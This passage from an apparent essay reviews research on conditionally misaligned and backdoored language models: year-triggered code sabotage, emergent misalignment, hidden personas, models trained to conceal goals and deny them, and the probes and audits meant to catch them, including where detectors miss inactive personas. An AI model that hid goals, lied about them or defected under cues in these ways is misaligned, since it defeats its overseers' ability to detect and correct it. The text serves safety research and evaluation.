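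The training data in this experiment contained the switch, so the two rules did not fit it equally well. A model that always wrote secure code would have done badly on the examples from 2024. The study therefore shows that a network can learn a rule of this form and keep it, but not that training tends to produce such a rule when the data don't require it. The rule's persistence is not very surprising. If safety training never presents the switching condition, both rules produce good behavior on every example, so there is nothing to correct.

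In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues report a model that learned a rule that switches at a date, although its training data contained only benevolent examples. They trained it on the goals of the Terminator in the film *Terminator 2*, a robot that protects people. When a prompt then gave the year as 1984, in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The training data fitted both "be benevolent" and "be the Terminator of whatever year it is", and the model's answers followed the second rule.

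The researchers chose examples that matched a famous character, though, and the model already knew the films from pre-training, so the switch followed from something it had learned and was not an arbitrary exception. An arbitrary date would be a harder test, and this experiment gives no evidence that a network would learn to switch at one.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all included a request for the same unusual answer format. After training, the model normally identified as ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a question requested that format, it took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

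A follow-up, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tried to reverse personas of this kind by putting normal assistant answers in the prompt. Its models showed the persona only when a question carried a certain tag. Normal answers *with* the tag reduced the rate at which the models identified as the persona from 60% to 0%, while normal answers *without* the tag raised it to 72%. A Bayesian would respond to the evidence in roughly this way, because the conditional rule predicts good behaviour without the tag. Such behaviour is no more evidence against that rule than 999 green emeralds are against grue(1000). Personas also became harder to reverse as training continued. After two passes through the training data, normal answers recovered about 68% of the original behaviour, but after five passes they recovered only about 14%. The tendency to generalise in this way appeared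 in models from three developers but not with every dataset.

### Narrow rules and general ones

Networks sometimes learn a more general rule than their examples require. In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset. In the examples, an assistant gave users insecure code they hadn't asked for, without warning them. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

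The examples fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a general one, "act maliciously". A model trained on the same code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, stayed well behaved in the standard tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explained why an assistant without bad intentions would write insecure code.

If the narrow rule were as easy to learn as the general one, some training runs should find it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset to look for such a solution. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well and behaved better elsewhere. This is some evidence that training favours the general rule, but a search through a few schedules could easily have missed a narrow one. Some questions also produced much more bad behaviour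 than others.

Other results from 2026 suggest caution about the exact rates. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the lengths matched, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. According to *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, longer test prompts also change the measured rate substantially. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* finds that misbehaviour spreads more readily to prompts that share a structure with the training examples, so "act maliciously" is only a rough description of the learned rule.

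### Good behaviour until a cue appears

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding good examples to the training data remedies emergent misalignment. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned on thousands of recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. In others, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue that recalled the harmful part of the data.

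| Model and training data | Misaligned answers without a cue | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them poisonous | 0% | The question mentions a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | Below 0.4% | The answer must be a Python string | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | The answer must be a Python string | 31.2% |
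| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | Near 0% | The answer must be a Python string | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users asked for to teach with | Near 0% | The prompt says the answer is for a class | 7.1% |

The fishing question produced the highest rate of the three recipe results that Dubiński and colleagues highlight. The other two were 4.3% and 1.4%.

Confirmation by elimination helps to explain the pattern. Training data that contains only insecure code fits the rule "act maliciously everywhere". Ordinary conversations refute that rule, but not the rule "act maliciously when the prompt looks like code". Adding good data can therefore eliminate the general rule and leave the conditional one, and the models then pass tests that don't contain the cue. Training on good conversations *after* the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two, although it did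 not remove the effect completely.

Developers also use *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to bad training examples that makes the behaviour seem acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without any instruction, seven of the ten gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. When the test included the training instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Chance also affected the results, as some models never claimed to be Hitler when the instruction was to be funny while roleplaying, and others did so up to 90% of the time.

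In most of these cases the switch was partly in the training data, since the models had seen bad behaviour in one kind of context and good behaviour in another. The models then extended the bad behaviour from poisonous recipes to harmful answers about other things. A model that defects late, the kind Bostrom worries about, would have no bad examples to learn from.

The cues were also signs of the training data rather than of a test. Still, if a request for a Python string can switch a model between two patterns of behavior, subtle signs of testing could too. To find out whether ordinary training produces models that rely on such signs, researchers would have to vary how realistic a test looks while keeping the task the same.

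### What counts as simple for a network

Large networks can represent almost any function that fits their training data, so their success on new cases must come from an inductive bias. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the problem with arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 to 18 and starts again from 0 after 18. A learner sees that an unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is f(x) = x, which takes 0 to 0. But

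g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits the three examples as well, and takes 0 to 9. Altogether, 19^16 functions fit, or about 288 quintillion, and exactly one in nineteen of them takes 0 to any given number. A learner that treats all functions alike therefore learns nothing about 0. Choosing a bias that worked on earlier problems doesn't escape this, because we can apply the same count to sequences of problems.

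Some kinds of preference for simple functions have a mathematical basis. Suppose a network has 100 *hidden units*, the small calculating elements between its input and its output. Each has 10 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and each weight can take 16 values, including zero. If a function needs only 5 units, we can fix their 55 weights, set the outgoing weights of the other 95 units to zero, and let the incoming weights of those 95 take any value. This fixes 150 weights, while a function that needs 50 units fixes 600. If we count only settings of this kind, random weights would compute the first function 16^450 times as often as the second. The argument for giving short programs higher probability is similar, because their unused bits could be anything.

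Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Buzaglo and others prove a version of this idea. In wide networks of a basic type, functions that a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large region of the possible weights. A random search for weights that fit the data is therefore more likely to find one of these functions. In experiments, networks found by random search do well on new cases, which suggests that some of the bias comes from the network itself rather than gradient descent.

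"Simple" here means that a narrow network can compute the function, which is related to having a short program but not the same. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the bias extends to all short programs, or how much it affects practical training.

For an ideal learner, they replace simplicity with *accessibility*. A rule is accessible if a short program can produce it with the help of everything the learner already knows, which they call its *information vantage point*. A program that prints *Hamlet* from scratch is long, but for someone who has memorised the play, the words "text of Hamlet" are enough. Let q be the learner's existing information, and let M^q be Solomonoff's method with access to q. For any data x and any rival predictor with program p, they prove that

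loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)] + a constant,

where both losses are log losses, and M^(p,q) has access to p as well as q. The logarithm measures how much information about the data the rival's program contains that q does not.

This limits how much someone who expects green emeralds can lose if they turn out to be grue(1000). If a rival predictor that forecasts the switch contains 40 bits of information that she lacks, she loses at most about 40 bits more than it does. She may lose all 40 on emerald 1001, as the bank's program did with its one large payment. Two people with different vantage points can still expect different colours. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their method may predict badly, but claim that no predictor a person could realistically build would do much better. This is a weaker reply to Goodman than a reason to expect green would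 be.

Accessibility seems to be the right notion for a language model that has finished pre-training. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest treating the training data or the weights as part of the model's vantage point. A full description of the Terminator would be long, but a model that has learned about the films needs only a short pointer to the character, including how it changes with the year. The same would be true of Hitler or a malicious assistant. This would explain why a few harmless facts can lead a model to adopt a whole persona, though nobody has measured the pointers. It would also make an honest and helpful assistant accessible, since the training data contains a great deal about those too. Theoretical arguments that simplicity favours deception depend on whether the pointer to a malicious assistant is shorter than the pointer to an honest one.

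### Features that people cannot name

In all these experiments, the researchers could put the competing rules into words. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner considers whether networks project features that people have no words for. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to mislead a network. In a famous case, changes invisible to people made a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

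In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found that such networks use features that people cannot recognise but that help to predict what is in a picture. Networks trained only on adversarial images did well on new, natural ones. When the team removed the unrecognisable features from the training images, the networks became harder to fool but also less accurate on natural photographs. Many researchers had assumed that the networks had picked up meaningless quirks of their training photographs.

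Buckner points out that Quine's appeal to an inherited sense of similarity explains why people start with certain predicates, but doesn't rule out that others are projectible too. Birds with an extra type of colour receptor can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Networks might likewise detect real regularities that people miss, for example in how proteins fold.

Buckner also warns that a useful feature may be an *artifact*, a product of the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light was, but it depends on the lens as well as the scene, so a rule that relies on flares may fail with another camera. This matters in practice, since the differences between the networks for detecting eye disease became clearer with a new type of camera.

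To distinguish real features from artifacts, Buckner recommends tracing how each kind arises, checking whether very different networks find the same feature, and testing whether interventions based on it work. If researchers can use a feature of a protein to change how the protein folds, the feature is probably not an artifact. These tests are sensible, but developers can apply them only to features they have noticed the network using.

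Here again, "simple" has to mean simple for the network. A network may easily use a pattern spread across thousands of pixels that no person could describe, while a rule that sounds simple in English may be hard for it to learn. So when developers list the rules their model might have learned, they may omit the one it actually learned, much as scientists have often failed to think of the theory that later replaced their own. But networks are not completely alien, since in experiments that Buckner cites, people who looked at nonsense images guessed a network's labels for them better than chance.

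### Predicting what training will do

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people and AI models can predict such generalisation from the data alone. They built a system that searched for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that looked like ordinary training material but caused one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The system fine-tuned a small model on each candidate dataset and measured what changed. It found 6,575 such datasets, many of which had similar effects on larger models and models from other developers.

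Ye and colleagues then gave 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time, although larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

The number of datasets doesn't indicate how often ordinary data have surprising effects, because the search selected for datasets that do. Such effects do sometimes occur without a search. For example, Ye and colleagues mention that data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest. If AI models can predict such effects better than researchers can, developers could use those predictions to set a prior before training. That prior would still rest on effects already observed, so it would be least reliable for behaviour that depends on a condition nobody has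 tested.

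## Evidence from inside the model

Two models that behave identically in every test may still compute their answers differently. Developers can look for such differences because they have all of a network's weights and can record its *activations*, the numbers its layers produce as it processes an input. As Laudan and Leplin noted, new instruments can distinguish between theories that older observations could not. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved the theorem about what finite tests can identify and concluded that identifying more would require information beyond a model's inputs and outputs.

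### What a detector would change

Suppose a detector examines a model's activations during tests. It fires on 90% of late-defecting models and on 5% of other models. Before using it, we think a particular model is equally likely to be either kind.

If the detector fires, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds are now 18 to 1 that the model will defect, a probability of about 95%. If the detector does not fire, the ratio is 0.10/0.95, so the odds are 9.5 to 1 that the model is not a late defector, and the probability that it is one is about 9.5%. If the two kinds of model behaved identically in the tests, passing any number of them could not have changed the odds.

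The result also depends on the prior:

| Probability of late defection beforehand | After the detector fires | After it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |

When late defectors are rare, most alarms are false, even with a detector this good.

This assumes we know the two rates. To measure the first, we need a collection of models that we know to be late defectors. But such models behave well until their switching condition arises, so we can identify them only if we built them ourselves or have already seen them defect, and the ones we have seen defect may be unusually clumsy. To measure the second, we need models that we know to be good, but any collection of apparently good models might include some late defectors.

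Suppose the detector fires on 90% of the late defectors that researchers have built, but on only 20% of those that arise by accident and 5% of models that never defect. If a model is equally likely at the outset to be an accidental late defector or to never defect, there is still a 46% chance that it is a late defector after the detector stays silent. Developers who assumed the 90% rate applied would put that chance at 9.5%.

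Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that models deliberately made to deceive may be a poor test of a detector. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A model trained to misbehave when it reads a certain phrase may be more like the opossum, and a detector that works on it might miss a model that plans its deception. A model told to play a deceptive character may also not be trying to deceive anyone.

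Researchers can try to install a false belief or a secret goal in a model, but they then have to check that the model has it. They can't check by asking the model once they have trained it to lie about it. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it claims. They argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors developed on simple cases work on planned deception, not that those detectors will fail.

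### Probes for defection

An early test used models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In 2024, Anthropic reported that a *linear probe*, which measures how far a network's activations lie along one chosen direction, could predict which prompts would make such a model defect.

The researchers found a direction using just two short texts in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They took the difference between the model's activations on the two texts as the direction. They then measured the model's activations along this direction for new prompts, before the model had written any of its answer.

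Neither text mentioned a year or computer code, yet the probe had an *AUROC* of 99.3%. This is roughly the chance that it scores a random prompt that causes defection above a random one that does not, so guessing would achieve 50%. The probe was responding to more than the date, because it also gave similar scores to the 2023 and 2024 versions of questions unrelated to code, which the model answered normally in both years.

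When the researchers applied the method to the original model, which had not had the defection training, the probe separated nothing, as expected. But on the defecting model, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The activations differed so much between coding questions that would cause defection and those that would not that even crude measurements could detect the difference. Anthropic warned that the defection training might have created this large difference, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not have it.

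The probe also may not show developers before release whether a model will defect. It separates prompts that trigger defection from prompts that do not, in a model that contains both responses, so if every test prompt gives the year as 2023, it has no defection to detect. After release, it could flag the first 2024 coding question in time to block the answer. That would be very useful, but the probe would be like a device that turns red just as someone picks up the first blue emerald, and gives no warning before then.

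### Audits for hidden objectives

An audit checks whether a model has a hidden objective at all. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores in ways its developers did not intend) and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then examined the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

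Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an older model with downloadable weights. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and installed each in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

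The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write the openings of many texts, which the model under investigation continued without the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they slightly lowered it.

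Some of the 14 behaviours had a switching condition. In one case, the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the tools for examining activations helped. It succeeded by having the model write the *user's* messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession. This is encouraging, because the agent didn't know what to look for. But the model's training examples were full of such users, and a model that developed a condition by accident might have no comparable examples to reproduce.

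These success rates correspond to the 90% in the detector example, but the study has no figure corresponding to the 5%. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so we can't tell how often it would have accused a model that had none. False accusations are a risk, because models often confessed to faults they didn't have when the researchers altered their activations to make them more honest. The agent's success rate with this method fell to 22.3%.

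Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour changes a small part of the network in ways that are fairly easy to interpret. Behaviour that emerges gradually throughout training may be spread more widely and harder to find.

### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, came closer to the case of two models that behave the same way. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the AI had knowingly said something false, and tested them on models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial about the same goal, but only one was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, so a flag carried a likelihood ratio of about 31 in favour of a lie.

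The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models in the study and just over 80% for two more. It was only 63% for the last, which was meant to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The probe did much better on that model (93%) once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, so the model may not have represented itself as having the goal.

A simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 91.3%, against the probe's 90.8%. This suggests that the models were not completely tied on behaviour, since the theorem about finite tests requires every possible reply to have the same probability.

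The most important result for late defection comes from a model that recommended a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers who wanted to rent computing power, but behaved like the original model with customers on the free plan. It told both groups that it had no goal of promoting Bird Labs. In conversations with business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while flagging 2% of honest ones. In conversations with free customers, it caught only 2% of the false denials.

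When the switching condition was absent, an alarm was as likely for a false denial as for an honest one, so the likelihood ratio was back to 1. The probe's scores still separated the two to some extent, with an AUROC of 75%, but not at the threshold that set off the alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate persona for free customers, and that this persona in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. They conclude that probing a model before release may reveal nothing if a dangerous persona is inactive at the time.

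This limits lie detectors more for some late defectors than for others. A deceptively aligned model pursues its real goal throughout testing, so it should be lying whenever it denies that goal, and a probe could detect the lie. The parcel network that relied on the colour of the labels was not lying about anything. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that even a hostile model may escape detection if it believes its hostility is justified, because it then lacks the internal conflict that probes rely on.

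### Arvan's objection and a reply

Arvan thinks that internal evidence cannot solve the problem even in principle. In his Scientific American article, he rejects Anthropic's claim to have "mapped the mind" of a language model by isolating millions of concepts in it. Researchers work out what a part of a network represents by observing it on some set of inputs. If a part has been active whenever the model was honest, it may represent honesty, or it may represent honesty until the model gains power. The observations fit both descriptions, just as the examined emeralds are both green and grue.

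A theorem partly supports this objection. Researchers often test whether a network implements a particular algorithm by matching its activations to the algorithm's steps. They then replace some activations with those from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any way of matching is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to untrained networks with random weights.

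An unrestricted match is like a language with words such as "grue", since a complicated enough translation can make anything look uniform. The problem disappears if researchers allow only linear matches, roughly those that give each step of the algorithm its own set of directions in the activations. But that assumes networks store information this way, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also says that rival explanations of a network can fit all the evidence, and that choosing between them requires further assumptions.

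Arvan is therefore right that internal evidence needs interpretation and that this interpretation is inductive. But internal evidence may still be better than behavioural evidence. Two networks with the same design and the same weights compute the same function, so if a model that will always be honest and one that will lie after gaining power have the same design, their weights must differ. Developers already have those weights, but they lack a way to work out from them what the network will do on inputs they have not tried.

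To remain indistinguishable from an honest model, a late-defecting model must pass behavioural tests and also look honest when researchers probe its activations, alter them, or have it write the user's side of a conversation. For example, a network that starts lying in 2040 has to use information about the date in answers where an honest network would ignore it, and researchers can search for that connection. Each method can rule out some late defectors that the others miss, much as each green emerald ruled out another grue hypothesis in case (b).

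This reply does not show that few late defectors would survive, or that the survivors are improbable. Adding methods helps less if they miss the same models. If two detectors of the kind in the example found nothing and their errors were independent, a 50% chance of late defection would fall to about 1%. If both miss the same models because the switching condition is absent, the chance stays at 9.5%, the same as with one detector.

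In theory, a model could also have hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection would find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) suggests that the amount of computation needed to answer questions about how a network works may limit what researchers can learn. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.
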